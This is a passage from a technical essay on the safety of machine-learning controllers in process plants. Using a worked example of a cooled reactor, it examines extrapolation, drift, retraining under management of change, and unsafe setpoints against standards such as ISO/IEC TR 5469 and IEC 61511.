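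The agencies mention IEC 61508 only in the appendix, in the definition of safety and its source note. They do not mention IEC 61511, ISO/IEC TR 5469 or safety integrity levels. They do not use the word "extrapolation" either, though their account of drift includes data unlike the training data. Safety instrumented systems appear once, in a passage on types of AI. The agencies class some of them as AI that does not use machine learning, although most process engineers would not expect a conventional trip to be called AI. The same category includes ladder logic, a common language for programming industrial controllers.

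The agencies explain their short list of standards by observing that current international standards on AI are mostly written for IT and that OT lacks AI standards of its own. This was largely true in December 2025, but ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers AI and functional safety and is not specific to IT, was already available. Although it is a technical report and contains no requirements, two of the three ETSI documents on the list are also technical reports.

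Another possible defence is that critical infrastructure covers too many industries for one safety reference. The agencies point out that each sector has its own safety states and procedures, and a standard for chemical plants is not much use to a rail operator. This is a fair reason to leave out IEC 61511, but a weaker one for leaving out IEC 61508, which is not tied to any one industry.

The agencies' guidance gives operators more to consult on attacks than on failures without an attacker. It refers to several detailed documents on poisoned training data, but for the risk that a model will overheat a reactor, it provides only a definition and a link to slides.

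### American texts before and since

The joint principles spread failures without an attacker over nine separate entries, whereas two earlier American texts gave them a category of their own. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security, to which CISA belongs, published safety and security guidelines on AI for the owners of critical infrastructure. The guidelines sorted the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design and implementation of AI. In the same month the Department of Energy's cybersecurity and emergency response office (CESER) published an assessment of AI in energy infrastructure, and its first category of risk was unintentional failure. Neither text is among the sixteen resources in the joint principles, which is a little odd, because both were by then more than a year old and one came from CISA's own department.

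#### NIST's plans

NIST is now working on a more detailed text. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) outlined a "profile" for critical infrastructure, a version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework adapted to one setting. They gave eight examples of AI systems with features that would make them easier to trust, and several of these features address failures without an attacker. One example is a plant monitoring system that operators watch for changes "outside verified regions of validity", which comes closer to addressing extrapolation than anything in the joint principles. Another is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully in adverse conditions and alerts its human supervisors. A third predicts and maintains a system's stability, with verifiable performance guarantees.

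A learned controller for the cooled reactor would need something like all of these. But the two-page concept note describes what the profile should achieve without giving any methods. It doesn't explain how an engineer would establish a verified region of validity, or what the plant should do when the process leaves it. The note says the profile will address fail-safe operation and deterministic behaviour, and will emphasise the "heightened need for adversarial robustness" at every stage. It names no functional-safety standard, but it asks for suggestions of other standards and industry conventions that the profile should align with, so process-safety engineers could propose some. NIST's *Concept Note* page, last updated on 7 April 2026, invites people from every sector to join a community of interest that will give feedback.

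NIST is also revising its guide to OT security, which many plants already use. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), issued in January, proposed new or expanded guidance on several OT technologies, including AI and machine learning. NIST released the draft fourth revision on 21 September. The announcement of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) does not list AI among the main updates, though the draft may still address it. The listed updates are coverage of more types of OT, a new structure based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, risk management across the whole organisation, and expanded advice on security controls and architecture. Anyone who wants the guide to cover learned controllers can send comments until 30 November 2026.

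#### Zero trust

Two other recent American guides apply zero trust to OT. Under zero trust, the operator assumes that an intruder may already be inside the network, and so keeps checking every user, device and communication. CISA (2026) published the first guide in April with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State. According to Jamison (2026), in *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*, it covers the difficulties of old equipment, operational constraints and the safety requirements of physical processes. Its priorities include dividing networks into zones, managing supply chain risks and strengthening identity and access controls. The guide seems to treat safety mainly as a limit on what security staff can do to a running plant.

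The NSA followed on 8 October with a guide mainly for owners of national security systems and defence networks, as MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reported. This guide does discuss AI. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the NSA says that organisations are adding AI to OT for efficiency and resilience, that this brings new risks, attack surfaces and opportunities for disruption, and that adversaries are using AI to find targets and write exploits faster. "New risks" could include a model's own mistakes. But zero trust deals with intruders, and for the reactor it would confirm only that a setpoint of 165 °C came from the learned controller.

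#### Incidents without an intruder

NIST has drawn the distinction more clearly in its work on incident response, the procedures an organisation follows when something goes wrong with its computers. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST plans to update its core guide to incident response and is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI. Part B, described only as "possible", would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. A reactor that overheats because its controller miscalculated the cooling would belong in Part B.

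This work covers what to do after a failure and is not specific to industrial plants, but it would still help them respond to failures without an attacker. A plant whose only AI incident procedure is for attacks might spend the first hour after a bad setpoint looking for an intruder.

Readers looking for later American guidance will need to search for both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov reported that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use the second term in place of the first in official communications. Under the order, the new term covers the same technologies, so a guide to super intelligence in OT may well be about an ordinary model that predicts pump failures.

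### Naming a failure and dealing with it

Of the texts published since December 2025, the joint principles and NIST's plans mention failures without an attacker, but only the joint principles contain much that an engineer can act on now. An engineer installing the learned controller on the cooled reactor could make the plant safer by following their advice to test the controller in stages, starting away from the plant; log its inputs and outputs; check its outputs against independent sensors; set thresholds for returning to conventional control; and add its failure states to the plant's safety procedures.

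The engineer would still have to decide which failure states to look for, where to set the thresholds, and when the testing is enough. A hazard study identifies many of those states. IEC 61511 and the ISO/IEC report on AI offer a starting point for the other two decisions, but the engineer would have to know about both documents already.

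## Extrapolation: operating outside the training data

Extrapolation is the use of a model in conditions its training data did not cover. Engineers can find some of a learned controller's failure states by searching the plant's records for days on which it would have controlled the plant badly, but the records don't include the conditions in which it would be extrapolating. Extrapolation differs from ordinary error, the scatter that any model shows in familiar conditions, which engineers can measure on records held back from training. It also differs from drift, in which a model stops fitting the plant because something has changed. A controller can extrapolate in a new situation even if the model, plant and sensors are the same as when it passed its final test.

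The Bureau of Indian Standards reprint of ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies a season that developers left out of the training data as "data drift". That is reasonable for a model that runs all year, but it groups gaps in the training data with gradual changes, and the two need different remedies. Monthly accuracy checks can reveal a slow decline, but they give no warning before the first hot day if the training data left out summer.

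### Why plant records are narrow

ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that "what is not in the data cannot be learned." A well-run reactor, for example, stays close to its usual temperature, so most of the 525,600 readings it logs in a year, at one a minute, describe a single state.

Operators can't easily collect the missing data on purpose either. Holding a live reactor at the edge of its cooling capacity would be reckless, and the safety rules that forbid it also keep the dangerous region out of the training data.

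Feedback control can also hide a variable's effect in the training data. On warm days the conventional loop opens the coolant valve further, so the reactor stays at 160 °C in the records whether the coolant is at 10 °C or 25 °C. A model trained on these records to predict reactor temperature will probably give coolant temperature almost no weight. But coolant temperature makes no difference in the records only because the loop had spare capacity.

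*Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar effect in a small office building used as a testbed. The researchers trained a recurrent neural network, a common type of model for time series, to predict room temperature, and its predictions were off by only 0.38 °C on average. But when they changed the model's input from 4 kW of heating to 4 kW of cooling, the predicted temperature stayed the same in the example they give. Across their trials, errors of this kind grew as they added training data. They suggest that the weather varied more in the longer records and that the network could not separate its effect from that of the cooling. Such a model would do well in accuracy tests on the building's own records but would be useless for choosing a control move.

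Training does not correct the model's output outside the recorded range. Many different curves fit the same readings between 10 and 25 °C but can give very different values at 36 °C. Training produces one of these curves, and the model outputs a number at 36 °C just as it does at 20 °C. Some models also estimate their own confidence, but according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, models that sort inputs into categories often fail silently with "incorrect but confident outputs", and not only at the edges of their training data. Developers can calibrate the confidence estimate, but usually only with data from the range they already have.

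### A hot day at the reactor

Suppose the cooled reactor's records cover coolant temperatures from 10 to 25 °C, and 160 °C was always the right setpoint in that range. Then a cooling tower fan fails during a heatwave, and the coolant reaches 36 °C. The learned controller still sets 160 °C. The reaction releases 1,250 kW at 160 °C, as before, but the maximum heat the cooling can remove depends on the coolant temperature.

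| Coolant temperature | Maximum removal at 160 °C | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 1,500 kW | 250 kW |
| 25 °C | 1,350 kW | 100 kW |
| 35 °C | 1,250 kW | 0 kW |
| 36 °C | 1,240 kW | −10 kW |

With coolant at 36 °C, the loop opens the coolant valve fully, but heat removal still falls 10 kW short of the heat release, a gap of less than 1%. The reactor warms slowly at first. A one-degree rise to 161 °C adds about 90 kW to the release but only 10 kW to the removal, so the shortfall grows to about 90 kW. With coolant at 20 °C, the loop could reverse the same rise with 70 kW to spare. With coolant at 36 °C, the shortfall reaches about 860 kW at the 168 °C alarm, and the operator has little time left before the independent trip at 175 °C.

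A setpoint of 155 °C would have been safe, because the reaction releases about 884 kW at that temperature and the cooling can remove 1,190 kW even with coolant at 36 °C. The permitted range of 150 to 165 °C includes both this safe setpoint and the one that leads to runaway.

A better model might use the valve position, which does show a trend in the records. The loop used 83% of the cooling capacity when the coolant was at 10 °C and 93% when it was at 25 °C. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% at about 37 °C and predicts 99.4% at 36 °C, so the cooling would be just sufficient. The true curve bends upward and passes 100% at 35 °C, so the cooling is insufficient at 36 °C. The line is off by less than two percentage points there, which would hardly matter on an ordinary day.

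### Tests outside the training conditions

It is hard to tell how often learned controllers fail outside their training data, partly because researchers often test them under the same kind of conditions they were trained in. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) compared agents with a hand-tuned recipe for a chemical batch process, using 50 new starting conditions of the same kind as those in training. The best agent with direct control of the process took longer per batch than the recipe and violated more constraints. In *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for power grids, agents trained under operating constraints performed poorly and still missed the safety thresholds. Agents in both experiments broke limits even though neither experiment tested extrapolation.

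The office testbed is the closest parallel to the hot coolant, and it used real equipment. The researchers trained a reinforcement-learning agent on roughly a month of data from January and February, then let it run the heating and cooling. On 11 March the weather was much warmer than anything in the training data. In the afternoon the room temperature rose above its setpoint, and the agent shut off the cooling. It made this mistake even though extra cooling always lowered the temperature in the simulated building where it was trained. Two days later the researchers replaced it with an agent trained on all their historical data, and the room then stayed close to the upper end of its comfort range.

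The same experiment also supports learned control. Deviations from the comfort range totalled 0.07 degree-hours a day under the learned agents, compared with 1.04 under the baseline, the standard building control sequences in ASHRAE Guideline 36. The March failure made a room stuffy for an afternoon, but a controller with the same record on a reactor would perform well on average and still have one runaway.

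Bøhn, Eidnes and Jonassen (2024), in *Machine learning in wastewater treatment*, measured the loss for predictions, but not for control. They used five and a half months of data from a pilot reactor at Norway's largest wastewater plant, where bacteria remove nitrate from the water. They developed their models on the first 80% of the period and tested them on the last 20%, when the water temperature had shifted with the season. The figures below are mean squared errors in estimating the nitrate leaving the reactor, so lower is better.

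| Model | Validation data | Later test period |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | 1.96 | 6.80 |
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 2.67 | 6.17 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 3.98 | 2.82 |
| Linear regression (ElasticNet) | 4.18 | 4.25 |

The two models that performed best in validation performed worst in the test. A developer who chose a model on validation results, as is normal, would have picked the convolutional network and seen its error more than triple. The linear model barely changed, but a simple running average scored 4.42, so the linear model's stability was of little value. The recurrent network improved, so complex models do not always extrapolate badly. The pilot also has no feedback loop, unlike the full-scale plant, whose records would probably be harder to learn from.

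Research on building control now deliberately tests controllers outside their training data. *ADAPT* (2026) moved simulated controllers from summer to winter and from Stockholm to Arizona, and back. It reports that its own method was substantially more robust than its rivals, and that earlier methods offer limited guarantees once the weather leaves the training range. A chemical plant has no ready-made equivalent of a second climate in which to test a controller.

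### Conventional controllers and operators extrapolate too

None of this is unique to machine learning. If an engineer had set the reactor's setpoint to 160 °C years ago and nobody had changed it, the reactor would go into thermal runaway on the same hot day.

More sophisticated conventional controllers also have this problem. Model predictive control uses a model of the process to plan its next moves, and its plans get worse when the plant behaves differently from the model. In *GP–RL–MPC* (2026), a simulation of a stirred tank reactor, conventional predictive control left persistent gaps between the target and actual values once the researchers disturbed the plant. Adding a learned component reduced these gaps. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a trial in homes, acknowledges that both methods can struggle to extrapolate.

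People extrapolate too. An operator who has never seen coolant at 36 °C may leave the setpoint alone because it has always worked.

But two differences matter for the reactor. The first is that an engineer can work out in advance where a conventional controller will stop working. For a setpoint of 160 °C, the heat balance gives a limit of 35 °C, which can be calculated without data from a hot day. A similar advantage helped in the home trial, where the learning agent used a simple thermal model of the house. The fitted value for the sun's effect was negative, which would mean that sunshine cools the house, but the model's structure still kept control within a safe range. A neural network without that structure has no comparable formula that an engineer can solve.

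The other difference is that a fixed setpoint keeps whatever reserve the engineer allowed, while an optimiser looks for savings and often finds them by cutting into that reserve. In *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins*, Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026) studied a learned simulator meant to help operators check a planned change before making it. A wastewater plant can save energy by blowing less air into its tanks, but too little air can cause a spike in nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. They tested 27 low-air plans on a detailed reference simulator. The safe plans saved a median of 2.41% of the aeration energy, and the unsafe ones saved up to 7.02%. The learned simulator predicted that 15 of the 17 unsafe plans would stay under the nitrous oxide limit. An optimiser relying on those predictions would have favoured the unsafe plans.

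### Finding the dangerous conditions in advance

CISA and ASD's ACSC consider it vital that operators understand the states in which an AI system can fail to give accurate and reliable results.

The process industry's hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is one way to find those states without relying on records. For each section of the plant, the team combines a property, such as flow or temperature, with a guide word such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse". Each combination is a deviation, and the team lists its causes, consequences and existing safeguards. On the reactor's coolant line, "more temperature" is one of the first deviations anyone would raise. The team would list the heatwave and the failed fan as causes, do the calculation in the table above, and require a lower setpoint whenever the coolant exceeds, say, 28 °C.

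An existing hazard study may not cover a learned controller. For example, a team that studied a reactor ten years ago may have relied on an operator to lower the setpoint in hot weather. If the controller now chooses the setpoint, that safeguard is gone, and the team has to assess the deviation again.

HAZOP teams normally consider deviations one at a time, so they can miss dangerous combinations. The main limitation with a learned controller is that HAZOP identifies conditions that endanger the plant, while the model may go wrong under other conditions. The team knows what a conventional loop will do when the coolant warms, but it has to run the learned controller to find out how it will respond.

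ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers a way to join the two by basing the choice of test data on the hazard and risk analysis, using four questions. Do the data include every hazardous scenario in the analysis? Do they cover the reasonable variations of each? Are they large and diverse enough? Does the model give stable results for cases that a person would consider alike? The reactor's records do not include every hazardous scenario, because they contain no data on hot coolant. The report suggests generating such missing data by simulation. The engineers could then run the controller at coolant temperatures from 5 to 45 °C, with fast and slow warming, and check that it does not choose 155 °C at one coolant temperature and 163 °C at a slightly higher one.

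Developers can also train a model on simulated conditions so that it has to extrapolate less. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent trained on many varied simulated buildings. It can only make small changes to the thermostat setpoint, within a safe comfort range. Training in simulation is probably the easiest improvement to make for the reactor, since the heat balance is well known. It would not help with hazards that the simulator leaves out, such as a side reaction that starts only at high temperature.

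### Noticing new conditions while the plant runs

Every study will miss some conditions, so ISO/IEC TR 5469 also describes ways to detect them during operation. A monitor checks the learned controller's inputs or outputs and, if it finds something abnormal, switches the plant to a non-AI back-up that may perform less well but is safe. This is one way to apply the "verified regions of validity" in NIST's concept note.

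The simplest monitor is a range check, which would switch to the back-up whenever the coolant temperature left the recorded range of 10 to 25 °C. It would have worked on the hot day, but it would also switch at 27 °C, when the cooling still has 80 kW in reserve at 160 °C. After a few such switches in an ordinary June, someone is likely to widen the range.

A range check also misses gaps in the training data that lie inside the range. Suppose the plant sometimes uses a stronger feed that releases 10% more heat, or 1,375 kW at 160 °C, and has only ever used it in winter. The cooling can remove 1,500 kW with coolant at 10 °C, which is enough, but only 1,350 kW with coolant at 25 °C, so the reactor runs away. The feed and the coolant are each within their recorded range, and only the combination is new. According to the technical report, simple boundaries are unlikely to detect such gaps, particularly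 when a model has many inputs. It suggests more elaborate anomaly detection for some cases.

Simethy and colleagues tested one of these more elaborate detectors. It measured how far each planned action and the plant's recent state were from past operation, and refused the most unusual cases. In a replay of records from the Avedøre plant near Copenhagen, it still accepted unsafe actions in about 27% of cases, because those actions resembled past operation. A stricter rule, which also required the learned simulator's predictions to be consistent with each other, cut this to about 5%. At a second Danish plant, Agtrup, the stricter rule accepted no unsafe actions but also refused unusual actions that would have been safe. Readmitting some of them, where the predictions were consistent, raised the share of accepted actions from 54% to 63% without accepting any unsafe ones.

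To check for consistency, the learned simulator predicts a plan's outcome twice, first in a single run and then in segments that begin where the air supply or the inflow changes sharply. If the two predictions fall on opposite sides of the limit, the system refuses the plan. In one case, the single run predicted a nitrous oxide peak of 0.0426, under the limit of 0.0465. The segmented run predicted 0.0549 and the reference simulator gave 0.0599, both over the limit.

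In a larger set of simulated plans, the check stopped 93 of 187 wrong approvals and blocked 16 of 653 correct ones. When the plans were 50% longer, it stopped none of 194 wrong approvals, although the plant had not changed. Stopping half of the wrong approvals is good for a tool that advises operators, but not nearly enough for a reactor whose safety would depend on the check.

CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that as operators' processes mature, their software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection. For a hazard that a HAZOP has already identified, that would be a step backwards. An engineer can check a fixed limit on coolant temperature against the heat balance, and the limit doesn't rely on a detection rate. Anomaly detection is more useful as an addition, to catch combinations of conditions that nobody anticipated.

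The back-up needs the same scrutiny as the controller. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, the monitor of a system with inertia must switch to the back-up while the plant can still reach a safe state. If the reactor's monitor waits until the temperature starts to rise, the coolant valve will already be fully open. If it switches earlier, but to a conventional loop with a setpoint of 160 °C, the reactor will still run away when the coolant reaches 36 °C. The back-up for hot days needs a lower setpoint, such as 155 °C, which engineers have to choose before the coolant gets that warm.

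## Drift and retraining

Drift is a model's loss of accuracy over time as the plant changes. Deposits build up on heat-exchange surfaces, catalysts lose activity, thermometers go out of calibration and suppliers change what they deliver. Engineers who choose 155 °C as the reactor's back-up setpoint for hot days are relying on the cooling to work as well as it did when they made the calculation, but it will get worse over months and years.

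### Three changes under one name

Drift covers changes in the plant, the sensors and the mix of inputs. Fouling (the build-up of deposits) or catalyst ageing changes the plant, so the same control move has a different effect. When a sensor changes, the same temperature produces a different reading.

The mix of inputs can change while the plant and its sensors stay the same. Suppose a model predicts heat release with an error of 1% on the usual feed and 5% on a stronger one, and the reactor runs on the stronger feed one day in twenty. The average error is 1.2%. If the plant starts using the stronger feed every other day, the average error rises to 3%, although the model is as accurate on each feed as before.

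Machine-learning researchers more often distinguish data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answer. A new mix of feeds is data drift and fouling is concept drift, while a faulty sensor can look like either. Unlike data drift, concept drift may not show in the inputs. CISA and ASD's ACSC mention altered production processes in their entry on drift, but not sensors or ageing equipment.

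### What the control loop hides

When clean, the reactor's cooling system can remove up to 10 kW for each degree of temperature difference between the reactor and the coolant. Suppose fouling lowers this limit by 0.1 kW per degree each week. The control loop opens the coolant valve a little further each week, which keeps the reactor at 160 °C. The middle columns below assume coolant at 20 °C.

| Week | Cooling per degree | Maximum removal at 160 °C | Share in use | Warmest coolant that can hold 160 °C |
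|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 kW | 1,400 kW | 89% | 35.0 °C |
| 5 | 9.5 kW | 1,330 kW | 94% | 28.4 °C |
| 10 | 9.0 kW | 1,260 kW | 99% | 21.1 °C |
| 12 | 8.8 kW | 1,232 kW | Not enough | 18.0 °C |

The reaction releases 1,250 kW at 160 °C throughout. During the eleventh week, the cooling capacity drops below about 8.93 kW per degree and can no longer remove all of that heat. At 8.8 kW per degree, it is 18 kW short. Until the eleventh week, the temperature readings from the reactor and the coolant supply stay normal.

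The last column shows that fouling also undermines limits engineers set by hand. A rule that lowers the setpoint whenever the coolant exceeds 28 °C leaves a wide safety margin in a clean reactor. By week 6, the reactor can run away with coolant at just over 27 °C, before the rule takes effect.

The learned controller is unlikely to detect the drift, because its training data come from cleaner months, when 160 °C was always right. If valve position is one of its inputs, the readings above 93% are outside that data, so the drift has made the controller extrapolate.

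A sensor error can look almost identical to fouling. If the control thermometer reads 1 °C low, the reactor settles at a true 161 °C and the valve at about 95%. Fouling that had cut the cooling to 9.4 kW per degree would produce the same valve position. If the thermometer reads 2 °C low, the cooling can't keep up, because at a true 162 °C the reaction releases about 1,436 kW and the cooling can remove only 1,420 kW.

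Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, tested how much hidden changes reduce the accuracy of a soft sensor, a model that estimates something a plant cannot measure continuously. The sensor estimated the concentration of the slurry leaving a 50-metre settling tank for mine waste in Nanjing. They trained seven kinds of model only on normal operation. In a new normal run, a recurrent network had an average error of 0.027 in the paper's units. In scenarios with hidden changes, such as a drop in discharge efficiency, its error was 22.96, about 850 times as large.

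All seven models had errors between 22.8 and 24.4 in those scenarios. A better model would probably not have helped, because the inputs contained very little information about the change. When a change did show in the inputs, such as a sustained high load, the best model's error rose only from 0.047 to 0.059. These were test scenarios, so they show how much harm a hidden change can do but not how often one happens.

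### Drift in working plants

Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026), in *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model*, trained a model on January data from a 660 MW power plant to predict the pressure drop of flue gas across an air preheater. The model explained about 98% of the variation in its test data. They counted it as failed once its daily error exceeded twice the test error three times in a row, which happened between 7 and 10 April. The researchers think a change in the data contributed to the failure, since the January data were ten-minute averages and the April data were eight-minute averages.

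They then updated the model by three methods, using data batches of two lengths. The error on the rest of April ranged from 0.038, about the same as in January, to 0.067, so some retrained models had nearly twice the error of others.

*Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-year record of about 1,200 batches of a chemical product. During that time, one raw-material supplier moved production to another site. In one example, predictions matched measured quality closely from July to December and became steadily worse from January to May. Retraining every five batches, or every week or two at three or four batches a week, worked best of the policies tested. Adjusting the model's settings at each retraining brought no further benefit.

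A plant cannot judge a retrained attack detector by its false-alarm rate alone. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, trained a detector on 2015 sensor data from a water-treatment testbed. On data from 2017 it raised three or four false alarms an hour. They then retrained it on the 2017 data and, separately, recalibrated its alarm threshold. Both measures kept false alarms at the intended rate on data from 2019, but neither version could still detect attacks effectively.

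None of these models controls equipment directly. Drift is probably harder to measure in a learned controller, because the controller's own actions affect the data that would reveal its mistakes.

### Detecting drift in time

In their maintenance example, the agencies suggest statistical process control, in which engineers chart a quantity, work out its normal spread, and investigate values outside it. A chart of the reactor's temperature would show nothing unusual for ten weeks. Valve position is a better choice, but it normally varies between 83% and 93% as the coolant goes from 10 to 25 °C, so the upper limit can't be much below 93%. The fouled reactor's valve passes that limit after about four weeks with coolant at 20 °C, but takes more than ten weeks in winter, with coolant at 10 °C. By then, a return to 20 °C would leave only about 4 kW in reserve.

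Using a residual, the difference between a measured value and a model's prediction, removes the effect of the weather. Engineers can use the clean reactor's heat balance to calculate the expected valve position at the day's temperatures, then subtract it from the actual position. If the difference normally stays within two percentage points, fouling pushes it outside that range in the third week, in both winter and summer.

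However, fouling, a 1 °C sensor error and a stronger feed all have the same effect on this residual. According to *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), simple error statistics give limited information about the source of a problem. Residuals are also delayed when the true value has to come from a laboratory. Zong and colleagues note that sampling, analysis and retraining can take hours or days.

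Many plants would also want several bad results in a row before acting, to avoid false alarms. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests retraining when a monitored measure exceeds its threshold for a set number of consecutive periods. If the measure is a daily average and the rule requires three periods in a row, this adds at least two days to the wait before retraining.

An independent sensor can help distinguish a thermometer error from fouling. If the control thermometer and the trip's own thermometer normally agree to within half a degree, comparing them continuously would reveal an error within minutes of its reaching 1 °C, before it used up the reactor's margin of about 1.8 °C. The comparison fails if both sensors drift together, for example if a technician calibrated both against the same faulty reference. It also does not detect fouling, so the plant needs the residual as well.

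Security monitoring is a poor substitute for monitoring drift. *BALLAST* (2026), a design for defending industrial control systems against attackers, treats gradual pump wear as a maintenance condition, not an attack. That distinction is sensible, but someone still has to handle the wear. In the paper's simulations, the plant model needed retraining beyond about 15% drift. That would be too late for the cooled reactor, which has no reserve left once it has lost about 11% of its cooling.

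### The argument over retraining

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to "Continuously update and refine AI models with new OT data". This advice is hard to reconcile with ISO/IEC TR 5469, reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, which warns that continuous improvement undermines verification. Where AI could affect a safety function, even indirectly, the technical report's example classification table allows only offline learning during development. It allows learning during operation only where engineers have isolated the AI from the safety function. IEC 61511 requires people to review, test and approve a modification to the safety system before making it.

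The conflict is smaller than the quotation suggests. The agencies also want operators to validate models in simulated environments before deployment. They describe updating as a way to improve precision and reduce false positives and negatives, which sounds more like a detector than a controller. ISO/IEC TR 5469 accepts that most real applications need some way to retrain. Both texts would probably allow engineers to retrain the reactor's controller offline, test it and then install it.

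The agencies do not explain who should approve a new version or which tests it must pass again. They mention a change management process only for recommendations that "more passive" AI systems make and people carry out. A plant could follow their advice and still let a vendor install a new setpoint optimiser every month after an automatic accuracy check.

Such a check could miss serious problems. *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems*, a review of learned models for filtration plants, warns that continuous retraining can make a model lose what it learned earlier, absorb faulty sensor data, or drift out of the range in which engineers validated it. All three could happen at the reactor. If the developers retrain in February on the last eight weeks of data, the new version may no longer be accurate for coolant above 15 °C. If the thermometer read 1 °C low during those weeks, the new version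 will treat a true 161 °C as the normal 160 °C. In both cases, it could still predict next week's temperatures very accurately.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 adds that new data mostly reinforce common conditions and can steer a model away from rare but real ones.

The argument for retraining is that a model nobody retrains also becomes unsafe. A controller that assumes 10 kW of cooling per degree will keep choosing 160 °C after the true figure has fallen to 8.8 kW. It is still approved, but the approval was based on the reactor's earlier behaviour. *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics*, a comparison of models on health, environmental and energy data, found that when sensor calibration drifted, the errors of models without updates rose by 450 to 580%. It concludes that periodic retraining is necessary even with well-maintained sensors. Some researchers therefore favour frequent small updates. *Incremental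 Multi-Step Learning MLP Model for Online Soft Sensor Modeling* describes a hydrogenation reactor model that learns continuously from new samples and is designed to retain its earlier knowledge.

Zong and colleagues tried a compromise, keeping the validated model frozen but adding a limited correction to its output, based partly on a large language model's reading of maintenance and shift records. This cut the error from changes that did not show in the inputs by about 20%. Removing a safeguard that shrinks doubtful corrections raised the reduction to 77%, but the system then overcorrected when the changes were visible in the inputs. Even with the model frozen, the corrected output still changes over time, so a control loop that used it would behave differently.

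Both sides have a point, and which is stronger depends on how fast the plant drifts compared with how fast engineers can test a new version. If testing takes two weeks and the cooling would take eleven weeks to run out, there is little reason to skip the tests.

### Like for like, or a modification?

Process plants use a procedure called management of change to decide how much review a change needs. Replacing a worn valve with another of the same specification counts as like-for-like and needs little review. Any other change is a modification, and someone has to consider how it affects the plant's hazards before it goes ahead.

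Retraining a model replaces its parameters, the numbers set by training, so the retrained model may behave differently even if it has the same inputs, output and permitted range of setpoints. It is therefore not a like-for-like replacement in the way that a valve built to the same specification is. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that a model without its parameters contains only limited knowledge of its task.

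Retraining a controller is a modification, even if the developers changed only the data. Recalibrating a thermometer also changes numbers, but the technician checks the result against a reference of known temperature. There is no such reference for the setpoints that a retrained controller will choose in conditions in which the plant has never operated.

Some updates are much closer to recalibration. Suppose the controller calculates its setpoint from the heat balance and the only fitted number is the cooling per degree. Changing that number from 10 to 9.5 lowers the maximum coolant temperature that can hold 160 °C from 35 to 28.4 °C, and an engineer can check this by hand. Plants that foul quickly therefore have a good reason to prefer such models.

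### A workable procedure

A full hazard study for every retraining would be so slow that plants would be tempted to put retraining off. Engineers could instead review the retraining procedure thoroughly once, then hold each new version to it. For the cooled reactor, the procedure might be:

1. Find the cause first. If the cooling surfaces are fouled, clean them, and if a thermometer is wrong, recalibrate it. Retrain for changes that will last, such as a new feed. For pump monitoring, *Unsupervised Multi-Sensor Condition Monitoring of AODD Pump Systems* recommends collecting new reference data after maintenance only once staff have confirmed that the equipment is running normally.
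2. Train offline on old and new records together, so that the summer data stay in, and keep a copy of every version.
3. Repeat all the hazard tests. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others. The tests should cover coolant from 5 to 45 °C and cooling from 10 down to 8.8 kW per degree, and a version fails if it ever chooses a setpoint that the cooling cannot hold.
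4. List the conditions in which the old and new versions choose setpoints more than 1 °C apart, and have a process engineer account for each difference.
5. Run the new version alongside the old one without letting it control anything, as *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* suggests, until it has passed its checks on live data.
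6. Have a named person with process-safety responsibility approve it. Install it while the reactor is steady, and confirm that the installed version is the approved one.
7. Choose in advance what to return to if the new version misbehaves.

In the last step, the reactor should return to its conventional loop, with a setpoint that is safe for the current state of the cooling. This step is easy to get wrong because software teams normally roll back to the previous version, which here is the one that drifted. A change that involves more than new data, such as adding an input or widening the range of permitted setpoints, needs a new hazard study.

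If the plant drifts faster than engineers can complete these steps, they can lower the setpoint while they work. At 155 °C, with coolant at 20 °C, the reactor could tolerate cooling as low as about 6.5 kW per degree. At 0.1 kW a week, fouling would take about 34 weeks to reach that point. The reaction would run about 29% slower at this setpoint.

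## Unsafe setpoints: permitted commands that lead to harm

Running the cooled reactor at 155 °C lowers its reaction rate by about 29%, and a plant installs an optimiser to recover such losses. The danger is that the optimiser will recover too much of the lost rate. An unsafe setpoint is a command that is valid, authenticated and within its permitted range, but hazardous in the plant's present state. The controller can write one without extrapolation or drift, even when the cooling surfaces are clean, the sensors are accurate and the coolant is at its usual 20 °C.

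### Two degrees too many

Suppose that on such a day the learned controller raises the reactor's setpoint from 160 to 162 °C. The permitted range is 150 to 165 °C, and the alarm is at 168 °C. The two heat-balance formulas give:

heat release = 1,250 × 2^(2/10) ≈ 1,436 kW

maximum removal = 10 × (162 − 20) = 1,420 kW

The cooling falls short by about 16 kW, or 1%. The conventional loop lets the reactor warm to 162 °C and then opens the coolant valve fully, but the temperature keeps rising. By 165 °C the shortfall is about 318 kW.

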